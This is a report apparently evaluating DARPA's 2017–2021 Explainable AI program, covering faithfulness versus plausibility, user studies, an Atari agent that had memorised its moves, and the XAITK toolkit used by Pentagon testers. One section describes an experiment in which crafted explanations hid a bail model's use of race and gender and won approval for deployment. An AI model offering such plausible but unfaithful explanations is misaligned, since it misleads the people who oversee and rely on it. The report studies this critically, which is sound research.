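# What Explainable AI Funding Produced, 2016–2022: Adoption, Faithfulness and Lessons for New Interpretability Money

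## The argument for funding explanations and how to judge the results

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making an AI system's outputs understandable to people. It overlaps with interpretability, the study of how a model produces its outputs, which includes work on the model's internal parts. Between 2016 and 2022, governments in the United States, Europe and South Korea funded XAI research, mainly arguing that people will not deploy systems they cannot understand. The best-known effort, which ran from 2017 to 2021, was the Explainable AI program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Defense Department.

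DARPA, the funder, made its case in *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019). It wrote that developers, users and senior leaders needed to "feel confident enough to deploy and use AI-enabled systems", which required the systems to explain their rationale in terms military users could understand and trust. According to this adoption argument, explanations create justified confidence, which leads to deployment. The argument persists in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025), which lists acceptance and adoption first among five purposes for explanations but is otherwise full of warnings.

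The original call for proposals, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), had a slightly different aim, which was for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Appropriate trust means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. The two aims coincide when a system is good, but an accurate explanation of a bad system should discourage people from using it. Anyone counting deployments would then record a success as a failure.

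### The chain and its weak links

The full argument is that explanation leads to understanding, understanding to appropriate trust, trust to deployment, and deployment to better outcomes. The psychologists who worked on measurement for the program treated the early steps as hypotheses. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) proposed that good explanations help a user form a good mental model (the user's own picture of how the system works), and that a good mental model brings appropriate trust and better performance. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for the program, gives a slightly different order, in which better mental models and better performance together produce the trust. Hoffman and colleagues offered ways to measure explanation quality, satisfaction, understanding, curiosity, trust and performance, but not deployment,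 the step on which the budget request depended.

Each step can fail independently of the others. An explanation may make people feel that they understand when they don't. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* they understand, and they cite research in which people overestimate their grasp of complex systems. They also warn that an explanation can overwhelm people with detail or reinforce a flawed mental model. Good performance doesn't prove understanding either. In one older experiment they cite, people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite having limited and even incorrect ideas of how it worked.

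Understanding a system does not guarantee appropriate trust in it. A user who relies on a system for sound reasons may see it make one mistake that no human would make, and then doubt all its outputs, even the good ones. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) cites a study of automation in which errors lowered people's trust without affecting overall performance.

A system that everyone trusts can also stay in the laboratory because nobody needs it enough to pay for it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, studied ten DARPA programs in *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) to see what helped their technologies reach users. The most important factors were military or commercial demand for the technology and a link to a research area in which DARPA had a lasting interest. Both were generally visible at the start.

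Finally, deployment can make decisions worse. Martens and colleagues imagine a judge who throws out a plea agreement after reading that unstable employment and a criminal record were the most important features in a prediction of reoffending, even though the model predicted a low risk. They also imagine a credit officer who cannot make sense of twenty feature scores and so ignores a model that would have improved the bank's lending.

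### Why models need explaining, and two ways to do it

A trained model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers that a computer sets during training. A lender's model might use an applicant's income, debts and missed payments to estimate the probability of default. Training repeatedly compares the model's outputs with what happened on past loans and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. Nobody writes a rule for rejecting people. A large neural network may have millions of these numbers or far more, and it combines them in layers, so the effect of income on the result depends on all the other inputs. An engineer can print every number and still not find out why a particular applicant was rejected.

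Older AI systems were easier to explain. As DARPA noted in its funding call, they reasoned in logical steps using more or less readable symbols, and a record of those steps could serve as an explanation. But they were expensive to build and too brittle for the real world.

One answer is to use an inherently interpretable model, simple or structured enough that a person can follow its calculation. The lender could use a short list of rules, such as rejecting anyone with three missed payments in a year, and the officer could check an application against it by hand. The other answer is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after training for a model that was not built to be readable. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) describes a common version called a surrogate, a simpler model that learns to imitate the original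 from its inputs and outputs. Post-hoc explanations can be global, covering the whole model, or local, covering one decision. Many local explanations are attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature contributed to one output. The popular tools LIME and SHAP both produce them.

Post-hoc methods are practical because many of them work on almost any model without rebuilding it. But Martens and colleagues find it ironic to remedy a complex algorithm with another one. Our credit officer now has one system that makes decisions and another that explains them, with no guarantee that the two agree.

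DARPA asked for both kinds of work and assumed an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, with the best-performing methods often the hardest to explain. If that assumption holds, post-hoc explanation is the only option wherever accuracy matters most. Where a readable model is just as accurate, the lender has little reason to buy an opaque one and then pay for an explanation of it. In its call, DARPA also suggested methods that would use "story generation" to "rationalize" plausible accounts of a system's reasoning, though a plausible account may not be true.

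### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the lender's model rejects an applicant because of missed payments, and the officer's screen gives "employment stability" as the reason. The officer accepts this because lenders care about steady jobs, but the model does not use employment stability. (The mismatch is an example from Martens and colleagues.) The explanation is plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, but not faithful, meaning that it does not accurately reflect what the model computed.

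Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the standard statement of the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and complained that researchers often conflated the two. They thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case, for instance when a judge mistakes it for the real basis of a prediction about reoffending. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness to the user as separate dimensions that each need their own evaluation.

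Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users also don't show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions by accepting the model's output when words were highlighted, but they would have learned nothing true about its reasoning. A more direct test is to delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. They wanted the same tests for supposedly interpretable models, because their interpretability is only a claim until someone checks it. They also thought perfect faithfulness was unattainable, since every explanation simplifies, and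 preferred to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and task.

An experiment on bail shows most clearly how an unfaithful explanation can weaken the adoption argument. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model to predict whether a released defendant would flee or commit another crime. It used race and gender, the two features that the law students in their study most wanted such a model to leave out. Forty-one of the students then saw either the model or one of three explanations of it, and answered whether they would trust the model "enough to deploy it".

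| What the students saw | Share willing to deploy | Match with the model's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% | 100% |
| Explanation including race and gender | 10% | 98.9% |
| Explanation without race and gender | 70% | 97.3% |
| Explanation without race and gender, but with past jail terms and missed court dates | 88% | 98.2% |

The model was the same in every row and only the explanation changed. The students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. With about ten people in each group, one student's answer moves a percentage by roughly ten points, so the gap between 70% and 88% means little, but the gap between 9% and 88% is too wide to dismiss for that reason. The students were answering a hypothetical question about a model designed to be objectionable, so the experiment shows that a misleading explanation can win approval, but not how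 often ordinary explanations do.

The last column also needs care, because high fidelity is not enough to show faithfulness. Lakkaraju and Bastani call this measure match fidelity and define it as 1 − *L*(*E*, *B*), where *L* is the average disagreement between the explanation *E* and the model *B* over the data. It compares only outputs. Suppose two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, always have equal values. A model that predicts yes when *x*₂ ≥ 0 and an explanation that predicts yes when *x*₁ ≥ 0 will never disagree, so fidelity is perfect even though the explanation uses the wrong feature. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove their general point with a case of this kind.

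### Three questions for every case

Judging each case requires asking how far the work got towards use, whether the explanations were faithful, and whether the funding caused the result. These questions need separate answers because a widely used tool may be unfaithful, a faithful method may have no users, and either may have come about without the grant later credited with it.

A five-step adoption scale is convenient for the question about use. It helps compare cases but is not a validated measure, and the steps are not equally hard. A project can also miss a step, for example by showing explanations to operators in a trial and then abandoning the software.

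| Step | What counts as evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published | A paper or report describes the method | Whether anyone else can run it |
| 2. Maintained as software | Somebody still repairs and releases the code | Whether it has users |
| 3. Used by developers | Identifiable teams build or check models with it | Whether anyone outside those teams sees the explanations |
| 4. Shown to operators or affected people | Explanations appear in a system in service | Whether decisions get better |
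| 5. Shown to improve deployed decisions | A comparison in real use, with and without explanations | Whether the gain carries over elsewhere |

DARPA's term for success is "transition", which means that a research result passes to a user who pays to continue it. GAO could not reliably report transition performance for the 150 DARPA programs completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014, because DARPA defined and assessed outcomes inconsistently. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) describes a project labeled "follow-on development" that GAO counted as a non-transition because its program funding had ended. GAO recommended regular assessment of transition strategies and wider release of technical data. The Defense Department declined, and neither recommendation was in force when the XAI program started in 2017.

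Even an undisputed transition may rank low on the scale. In an earlier review of defense transition programs, GAO found that about a quarter of projects had gone to organizations such as test centers for further development. Most of the programs stopped tracking projects after the handover, which limited what they could learn about the benefits.

### Citations, downloads and acknowledgements

When direct evidence of use is missing, people turn to counts, most commonly of citations, which are mostly evidence about step 1. *Status drives how we cite* (2020) surveyed 9,380 authors about 17,154 citations they had made and found that 54% reflected little or no influence. These citations were concentrated among lightly cited papers, while famous papers were more influential than their raw counts suggest. A very high count is therefore decent evidence that other researchers noticed a paper, but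 not that an analyst or a loan officer ever saw an explanation.

Downloads look closer to use, at steps 2 and 3, but the counts include automated downloads as well as those by people. The Python Package Index (PyPI), the main source for installing Python software, does not display download figures. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, stored copies lower the counts, mirror sites can raise or lower them, and scripts can inflate them. In *PyPI in the face*, a 2025 talk about the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Estève compared about 100 million downloads a month with 1.2 million visitors to the library's website. On one day in May 2025, more than half the downloads came from Amazon's version of Linux, and the most downloaded release that year dated from 25 December 2021. Estève guessed that automated cloud jobs were the cause. The talk's EuroSciPy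 abstract mentions a package that fails on installation but still gets 50,000 downloads a day.

Installing a package also downloads the packages it depends on, so a tool's download count can include people who have never heard of it. A logging fault also made recorded totals before July 26, 2018 about ten times too low, so a graph that crosses that date will show a surge that did not happen. Estève thought the figures could fairly be used for a general idea of adoption, but that using them to compare two packages or explain why one grew would be misleading.

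On the third question, funding acknowledgements show only that support existed, and they can leave unclear which program it came from. *Metrics for Explainable AI* credits the Air Force Research Lab, although it makes recommendations for DARPA's XAI program. It is harder still to establish what would have happened without the money. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren compared successful and unsuccessful applicants to the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2000. They found that a standard research grant led to about one extra publication over five years, an increase of about 7%. One possible reason the effect was so small is that unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere.

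That figure does not apply directly to XAI because it counts papers in medical research. DARPA also set the topic itself, which may have drawn in people who would otherwise have worked on something else. Few XAI projects have a comparison group of rejected applicants, so evaluators often have to rely on dates to judge what a grant made possible. A grant that began after a method was published cannot have paid for its invention, though it may well have paid for the software that made it usable.

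## The DARPA Explainable AI program, 2017–2021

DARPA issued its call for proposals on August 10, 2016, with David Gunning as program manager, and planned four years of work starting in May 2017. It wanted explanations for end users, people who depend on an AI system's output but have no part in building it. Its two examples were an intelligence analyst who must decide which of an algorithm's recommendations to investigate further, and a test operator who tries out a new autonomous system and must decide how to use it in future missions. Each developer team therefore had to deliver both a model and an interface that explained the model to these users.

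### Three strategies and two kinds of problem

DARPA offered three strategies as illustrations, and teams were free to combine them or propose something else.

Deep explanation meant changing a deep neural network so that it either learned features people could recognise or produced its own explanations. Engineers might do this by choosing different training data, layer arrangements or training objectives. DARPA also raised the possibility of training a second network to explain the first, much as existing networks captioned photographs, "without explicitly identifying" the features that the first network used. Such a network could write fluent explanations that had little to do with the first network's calculation.

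The interpretable models strategy replaced the opaque network with something more structured, such as a short list of rules or a model of causes and effects. DARPA wanted some of these models in the program even if they performed worse.

Model induction used a surrogate model to explain the original model without changing it. DARPA's example was LIME, which was already published, so this strategy began with a working tool that the program had not funded.

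The teams would test their methods on two kinds of problem. In data analytics, a model had to pick out events of interest from a mixture of video, images and other data. Such models raise false alarms and can become outdated, so an analyst has to keep checking them. In autonomy, a model had to control a simulated system, such as a drone, using reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). DARPA cared much more about explanations of decisions that mattered to a mission than about how the system controlled its motors. The teams would use datasets and simulators for all of this work, so even a perfect result would not by itself have given an explanation to the operator of a working system.

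The schedule had two phases. For the first 18 months, teams would demonstrate their technology on problems they had chosen themselves. The remaining 30 months were for "Comparative Evaluations", in which a government evaluator would set the same problems for all the teams working in an area. The evaluator would give each team training data and a description of the users' tasks, and the team would train a model and attach its interface. The evaluator would then measure the model's accuracy and how much the explanations helped people. It would also test existing machine-learning methods with a basic interface as a baseline. DARPA wanted the problems to vary and become harder so that teams could not engineer a system for one test.

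### Eleven teams, a group of psychologists and an evaluator

DARPA chose 11 developer teams. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, described their approaches one year into the work.

| Team leader | Problem area | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Both | Networks with readable structure, extra networks that explain others, and explanations fitted to what the user believes |
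| Charles River Analytics | Both | Experiments on a trained model to work out what causes its decisions |
| UCLA | Both | Graphs of scenes, actions and causes, which the system explains in a dialogue |
| Oregon State | Autonomy | Visual and written explanations that help testers find flaws in game-playing agents |
| PARC | Autonomy | A cognitive model that translates a simulated drone's decisions into terms it shares with the user |
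| Carnegie Mellon | Autonomy | Explainable reinforcement learning, including ways to trace an action back to the training data |
| SRI International | Analytics | Answers to questions about images and films, with the visual evidence |
| Raytheon BBN | Analytics | Matching a network's neurons to concepts such as wheels, then writing sentences about them |
| UT Dallas | Analytics | Probabilistic logic models that users can inspect and correct |
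| Texas A&M | Analytics | Simple models that imitate deep ones |
| Rutgers | Analytics | Choosing the training examples that best teach a user how a model decides |

A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), had to summarise what psychologists knew about explanation, advise the developers and build a model of how explanations affect people. IHMC's model follows the familiar chain from explanation to mental model to performance and trust, and adds an account of how trust changes. Users may at first trust or distrust the system for poor reasons, but they should develop appropriate trust as they explore how it behaves, including in unusual cases and when someone deliberately fools it.

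IHMC attached a test to each stage, but DARPA had originally hoped for more. In its call for proposals, DARPA wanted a computational model that could predict how effective an explanation would be, which IHMC would check against the developers' results. In February 2018 DARPA expected to have the model in fiscal year 2019, and a year later it still planned to refine the model in 2020. The initial model that Gunning and Aha published is a diagram, which is a useful guide to what to measure, but nobody could use it to calculate whether one explanation would work better than another.

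IHMC's group also advised the developers on running experiments. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* recommends that AI researchers describe their participants, instructions, tasks and control conditions as fully as experimental psychologists do. It also recommends measuring how well the person and the machine perform together, because good performance by either one alone may not carry over to the pair. It adds that taking part in an experiment can itself lead people to explain the system to themselves, which matters when interpreting the program's results. A participant who has to predict an AI's next move 14 times will think hard about the AI, whatever explanation is on the screen.

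The Naval Research Laboratory was the program's independent evaluator, and David Aha led the evaluation. Aha and Gunning's article is best read as an inside account, because it describes a program that they ran and evaluated.

### The money

DARPA's budget books list the program by fiscal year, which for the US government begins in October.

| Fiscal year | Amount | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
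| 2017 | $11.1 million | Past year, in the February 2018 book |
| 2018 | $17.4 million | Past year, in the March 2019 book |
| 2019 | $18.8 million | Estimate, in the March 2019 book |
| 2020 | $26.1 million | Request, in the March 2019 book |

These figures add up to about $73 million, but that is not the final cost, because the 2020 figure is only a request and the sum leaves out fiscal year 2021, when the program was still running. Requests could also shrink, as when DARPA asked for $22 million for 2019 but a year later put that year's figure at $18.8 million. DARPA attributed the increase it requested for 2020 to more development, faster integration of the techniques into machine-learning systems and wider testing.

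Charles River Analytics, which develops intelligent systems, said its four-year contract was worth nearly $8 million. Its team included Brown University, the University of Massachusetts at Amherst and Roth Cognitive Engineering.

### What the experiments measured

DARPA thought automated scoring alone was not enough to evaluate an explanation. In its call for proposals, it envisaged automated checks for everyday use, cheap online experiments perhaps once a month, and intensive studies with people once a year. The user studies probably owe more to DARPA's funding than any other part of the program, because DARPA required machine-learning teams to run them.

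For the first phase, the Naval Research Laboratory prepared a template with IHMC's help, and the teams ran their own experiments. Gunning and Aha list four conditions:

- **Without explanation:** people use the XAI system but see only its outputs.
- **With explanation:** the system explains every recommendation, decision or action.
- **Partial explanation:** the system leaves out some parts of its explanations.
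- **Control:** people use a state-of-the-art system that cannot explain itself.

Comparing the system with and without its explanations isolates their effect, since the model is the same in both. The partial condition helps show which parts of an explanation matter. The control uses an opaque model because an explainable one may perform worse. Suppose analysts find 80 of 100 important events using an explainable model without its explanations, and 88 with them. The explanations have helped, but if the same analysts find 90 events using an opaque model, they would do better to use that instead.

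The evaluation covered the model's accuracy and five aspects of its explanations: their quality against set criteria, users' satisfaction, users' understanding of the system, users' performance, and appropriate trust. It had no separate category for faithfulness. Gunning and Aha list an explanation's accuracy only as something for users to rate, along with its completeness and usefulness. This is open to Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to judging faithfulness by human inspection.

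The test of understanding, in which users predict what the system will do in new situations, comes closest to checking whether an explanation is faithful to the model. A false explanation should often lead to bad predictions, but not when the feature it names is closely correlated with the one the model uses.

### The common problems that never appeared

DARPA wanted common problems, and said in the call that it hoped to avoid "a unique, tailored problem for each research project". It had a good reason, because a team that chooses its own test can choose one on which its explanations are likely to help, and its results then provide little evidence about whether another team's method would have done better.

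The plan weakened over the next three years. In February 2018, DARPA still intended to define "a set of common test problems" during 2019. In March 2019, DARPA repeated the plan without the word "common", though it promised to evaluate the systems on "government-selected test problems" in 2020. That summer, Gunning and Aha wrote that the developers and the evaluator would both select problems for the second phase. They also called this phase "Government Evaluations" instead of DARPA's earlier "Comparative Evaluations".

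In the program's final year, Matt Turek, who led it with Gunning, summarized it in a set of slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)* (Turek, 2021). The slides report no comparison between teams. The Charles River and Oregon State teams both worked on autonomy and used the strategy game StarCraft II in their later studies, but they built different games inside it and gave their participants different tasks. The evaluator may have set some problems for individual teams, but the contest that DARPA had planned seems never to have taken place.

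A direct comparison of the methods would have been difficult to run. Only six teams worked on autonomy and eight on analytics, with three in both groups, and their methods explained very different things. No obvious test would suit both Rutgers' chosen examples and PARC's account of a drone's flight path. Still, the program set out to give future developers a range of design options and ended without ranking them. A developer choosing between heat maps, written reasons and example cases would have to compare experiments with different tasks, users and measures.

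### Guided Zoom and the accuracy of models

DARPA had expected more explainable models to be less accurate. Gunning and Aha illustrated this trade-off with a graph that had decision trees at one end and deep learning at the other, and Turek used a version of it two years later. Both called the graph "notional", so the positions on it are not measurements.

A technique called Guided Zoom, from the UC Berkeley team, goes against the expected trade-off. It addresses a problem in which a network has to tell apart very similar things, such as two variants of an aircraft. The network makes an initial prediction, and an algorithm originally designed for explanation identifies the visual evidence behind it. Guided Zoom then compares this evidence with the evidence the network acquired for its classes during training. If they do not match well, it can change the prediction. Turek gave results for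 a standard image network, ResNet-101:

| Images | Network alone | With Guided Zoom |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% correct | 85.0% correct |
| Dogs | 86.9% correct | 88.3% correct |
| Aircraft | 87.5% correct | 88.9% correct |

On birds, the technique cut the error rate from 17.7% to 15.0%, removing about one error in seven. This useful gain shows that explanation methods can be worth having for reasons unrelated to anyone's confidence. But the technique does not require anyone to look at an explanation, so the result does not support the argument that explanations lead people to deploy AI. It also does not prove that the explanations are faithful, because pointing to an informative part of a bird could improve accuracy even if the network had not relied on that part for its first prediction.

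### Preference and trust

By 2021 the program's user studies had involved about 12,700 people, according to Turek. About 10,800 of them (85%) did an experiment on their own, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video call. The total combines many experiments with different systems and questions, so the sample behind any one finding is smaller.

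Turek's first takeaway was that users prefer AI systems that explain their decisions over systems that don't. This is plausible, but it is the least informative of the effects because people can prefer an explanation that misleads them, as the law students did in the bail experiment.

Turek gave no effect sizes for the takeaways, and the report cited beside them covers only the first phase. According to two of the takeaways, explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong and particularly valuable for unusual cases. These findings complicate the case for deployment. If they are right, much of the value of explanations lies in helping people reject an output, which counting deployments would not measure.

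The other takeaway came from the UC Berkeley team, which built a self-driving system that could adjust its behaviour to follow written rules from its user, and tested it on example driving situations. Turek reported that this improved safety and raised trust significantly more than explanations alone. People may feel more confident in a system they can correct than in one that only explains its decisions. A manager who wanted users to accept a system might therefore do better to spend money on letting them control it. The finding doesn't establish whether the extra trust was justified.

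### Understanding an agent

Oregon State tested how well different explanations helped people understand a game-playing agent, an AI system that chooses a series of actions. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) summarised several years of these experiments.

In the largest study, 124 people watched an agent play 4-Towers, a simple game in which it controlled a tank in the middle of four areas and chose which area to attack. The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group saw no explanations. Another saw saliency maps, which use colour to mark what the agent was focusing on. A third saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected from each action. The last group saw both. Over a two-hour session, everyone worked through 14 of the agent's decisions. They predicted each decision, saw what the agent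 did along with any explanation, and finally wrote down how they thought the agent worked.

The two measures of understanding produced different results. Only the people who saw both kinds of explanation showed significantly better understanding of the agent in their written descriptions than those who saw none. The reward bars helped people predict the agent's next move more than the saliency maps did, but every group did well on some decisions and badly on others. Dodge and colleagues found no evidence that any group's predictions improved over the session.

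A person could describe the agent better and still be unreliable at predicting what it would do. An evaluator using only the written descriptions would have recommended the combined explanation with some confidence, but the predictions gave much less reason to recommend any option. There was no clear winner, and a single team compared the four options on one small game.

Dodge and colleagues wondered whether people struggled to form a coherent picture of the agent because the agent itself lacked a coherent model of the game. They therefore built a new agent that learned to predict how a game would develop and chose its actions by searching a tree of possible futures. They regarded the full tree as a complete and accurate explanation of each decision, but it was far too large to show to anyone, so users saw only a selection of its branches. A learned function estimates how good each final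 position is, and even the full tree does not show how it arrives at that value.

Twenty-two students with no expertise in AI then tried to assess an agent, 11 with explanations that looked ahead and 11 with explanations that did not. In the look-ahead group, the researchers counted 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on an explanation, compared with 20 in the other group. Ten of the 11 people in the look-ahead group made at least one such statement, compared with five in the other. This is encouraging, but the look-ahead group also had more material to talk about, and the count of "bug reports" included cases where a participant found the explanation confusing, so the higher numbers do not necessarily mean better understanding.

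Other teams also reported early gains. Gunning and Aha wrote that Rutgers' selected examples helped people reason more accurately about a model when the images were unfamiliar. With familiar images, the examples helped people match their trust to the quality of the model's predictions.

### An agent that had memorised its moves

Oregon State had only suspected that an agent might have no coherent basis for its actions, but the Charles River team found one that had none. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team trained an agent to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers the paths of a maze while avoiding enemies. The agent regularly finished all or most of the first level. It would move towards an enemy and turn into a side path at the last moment, which looked like skilful evasion.

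The team wanted to explain such moves with counterfactuals, statements about what the agent would have done if something had been different. A good explanation might be that the agent turned west to avoid an enemy and would have carried on if the enemy had not been there. The method was to change one thing in the game, hold everything else constant and see whether the agent acted differently. Repeating this many times would produce a causal model of the agent's decisions.

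The explanations made no sense, and after much debugging the researchers began to suspect the agent rather than their software. They removed some or all of the enemies, marked parts of the maze as already visited and moved the player to different places. The agent's score fell sharply each time, even though some of the changes should have made the game easier. It had memorised good moves for the situations it usually encountered and had no general rule about enemies or unvisited paths. Druce and colleagues compared it to an actor who leaves the room because the script says to, and who doesn't know what to do in a scene the script doesn't cover.

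They then checked whether other ways of training agents had the same weakness. In the game CoinRun, after training on 10,000 variants, the type of algorithm they had used for Amidar coped with about 80% of new variants and an alternative, PPO2, with about 90%. In a simpler task, balancing a pole for 500 steps from unfamiliar starting positions, the original algorithm succeeded in 82% of tests and PPO in 92%. All the algorithms they tried were prone to the weakness when trained in a single environment.

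This may be the program's best argument for testing faithfulness. A method designed only to give convincing reasons could have explained the last-moment turn as a clever escape, and most viewers would have accepted it. The Charles River method checked its explanations against the agent's behaviour, and when they failed, they exposed a flaw in the agent. Anyone considering using the agent outside its usual game would have wanted to know about that flaw, though the right decision would then have been to keep the agent out of service.

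Even with an accurate causal model, someone has to choose which causes to include in an explanation, because many different changes, one large or several small, might have altered the decision. Druce and colleagues borrow an example from philosophy in which flowers die because nobody watered them. The flowers would have lived if the gardener had watered them, or if the Queen of England had, but only the gardener's failure to water them is a sensible explanation. The researchers had no general way to make software rank true explanations by relevance.

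### Better decisions, with coaching

The Charles River team's final study tested whether explanations could improve people's performance. Its first attempt, which used StarCraft II, had limited success because people without a background in AI couldn't learn a sophisticated agent's habits in about an hour. The team settled on a small custom game in which soldiers defend a base against waves of enemies. A player could command both groups of soldiers or hand one group to an AI. Points depended on how many soldiers survived and how much damage the supply depot took, so players could score higher by knowing when the AI would be useful.

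The researchers gave the AI hidden flaws that made it play badly in about a third of the waves. One version failed whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. It would stop shooting and walk towards the enemy. Participants played alone, then with the AI, and then with the AI after studying explanations of its actions in recorded games.

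Druce and colleagues found that after receiving the explanations, people understood the AI better and scored higher, so the gain was in performance and not only in satisfaction. They found no evidence of a significant improvement before the explanations. Participants became better at choosing when to use the AI, and some worked around its flaws, for instance by luring enemies out of the quarter of the map where it failed. The researchers had planted these flaws, so they knew what a correct explanation should contain.

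The study's design limits the result. The flaws followed clear rules that a person could learn and exploit, but a real system's failures may have no such pattern, as the Amidar agent had shown. Participants also saw the explanations last, after practising the game, and had a guided tutorial in which they read explanations aloud and reflected on them. Druce and colleagues describe no comparison group that received the same time and coaching without the explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from practice and attention.

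The participants needed coaching to interpret the AI. Each had played 50 to 100 hours of StarCraft II and was used to commercial game AI, which designers tune to behave sensibly. Some saw a few failures, called the AI terrible and were reluctant to use it again. Others understood a faithful explanation but rejected it as implausible, because no human would fail in that way. People also described the AI as scared or overwhelmed, and read elaborate tactics into simple behaviour such as attacking the nearest enemy. Druce and colleagues suggest that a simpler, more predictable AI could make a better teammate than a more capable one that is harder to understand.

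Consistent with this experience, Turek concluded that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for them to help, and that the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. By contrast, Gunning and Aha reported that in SRI's initial studies, showing visual evidence with an answer substantially improved users' performance.

Dodge and colleagues at Oregon State tested the value of coaching more directly. They adapted the after-action review, a discussion method the US Army developed in the 1970s. Before each decision or group of decisions, users say what they think should happen. They then watch what happens, study the explanation, describe why the AI acted as it did and note what they have learned. In the final experiment, two groups of experienced strategy gamers without AI training looked for ten flaws in an agent's reasoning. Both groups had the same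 explanations, but only one followed the review process. Its members filed an average of 13.2 problem reports, against 6.3 in the other group. They also found significantly more of the ten flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct.

Looking for flaws before deciding when to rely on an agent is very close to the job of the test operator DARPA described in 2016. Dodge and colleagues concluded that explaining an AI system is a form of education, which needs exercises and a teaching plan as well as good material. Because everyone in the experiment had explanations, the difference between the groups measures the effect of the review process. The experiment did not test how many flaws the gamers would have found by reviewing the agent's play without explanations.

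## What became of the program's software and prototypes

DARPA said the program would end by delivering a toolkit of machine-learning and interface software that others could refine and move into defense or commercial use. A Pentagon customer has paid for one part of that toolkit, but that customer tests AI models and does not operate them in the field.

### The toolkit and the library inside it

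Kitware, a software company in New York State, built the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK). It had taken part in the program from 2017 but led none of the 11 teams. According to Kitware (2023), it wrote the first version of the toolkit during a one-year follow-on project. *Xaitk-Saliency* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues, 2023) describes XAITK as a searchable repository of explanation methods for analytics and autonomy, the program's two problem areas. One component, XAITK-Saliency, is a Python library that produces heat maps marking the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. The Air Force and DARPA funded that work.

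Code in a repository needs upkeep to keep running as the software around it changes, and Kitware has done this work for XAITK-Saliency. Its *Release Notes* (2023) list 21 versions, from 0.2.0 to 0.14.1. OpenTeams' *XAITK Tutorial*, a guide to running the library inside a larger testing framework, shows a warning that a component the library depends on could be removed as early as November 30, 2025. OpenTeams therefore probably ran the library in 2025 or later, and Kitware still had some upkeep to do.

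The library covers only a narrow part of what the program studied. In 2023 it had five algorithms, all of which probe a finished model by altering its input and watching the output. It had none of the program's causal models, written explanations or teaching examples. According to XAITK, the library is meant for data scientists and developers, whereas DARPA had wanted explanations for people who had no part in building the system.

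The oldest of the five algorithms dates from 2014, three years before the program began. The others appeared between 2018 and 2021, and some have authors who also worked on program research. For example, two of the researchers behind RISE, which hides random parts of an image, also worked on Guided Zoom. DARPA may therefore have helped pay for some of the methods as well as the packaging, though shared authors don't prove it.

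Testers would still have had other explanation software without DARPA's money. Hu and colleagues name several existing toolkits, including Captum and InterpretML, and argue that these are often tied to particular machine-learning frameworks. XAITK-Saliency needs only a model's inputs and outputs, which is convenient for a department that buys models from many suppliers. This is a smaller contribution than making explanation possible.

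### How the Pentagon's testers use it

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) exists to speed up the military's use of data and AI. Its head of testing, Jon Elliott, listed the DARPA toolkit as a current capability in August 2022. In *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities*, Elliott (2022) suggested using it to see which features a model relies on, study failures and unusual cases, and establish "justified confidence" in the model. He closed the presentation by asking the audience, "Do these tools provide value to you?" So although the toolkit was available, CDAO was still finding out whether anyone needed it.

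That November, CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, asked companies for prototypes for the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), as Bennet (2022) reported in *DoD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation*. JATIC is a set of shared software tools for testing AI models across the Defense Department. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) lists Kitware's toolkit, XAITK-Saliency, among 11 JATIC tools, with the task of generating heat maps for a model's predictions.

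Hu and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how it could help. Two models detect aircraft in overhead images equally well, but one has learned to recognise wings and engines and the other the aircraft's shadow. The second will fail when there is no shadow. A tester couldn't tell the models apart by their test scores but might be able to with a heat map.

Producing the map takes a lot of computing because the library reruns the model each time it hides a different part of the image, and records how the detection changes. In the OpenTeams tutorial, a map made from 200 masked copies of an image was noisy, and one made from 1,000 was clearer. Because a person also has to interpret each map, OpenTeams recommends choosing a few interesting images, such as those on which models disagree. The library is therefore much more suitable for investigating particular failures than for checking a model's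 behaviour across a whole dataset.

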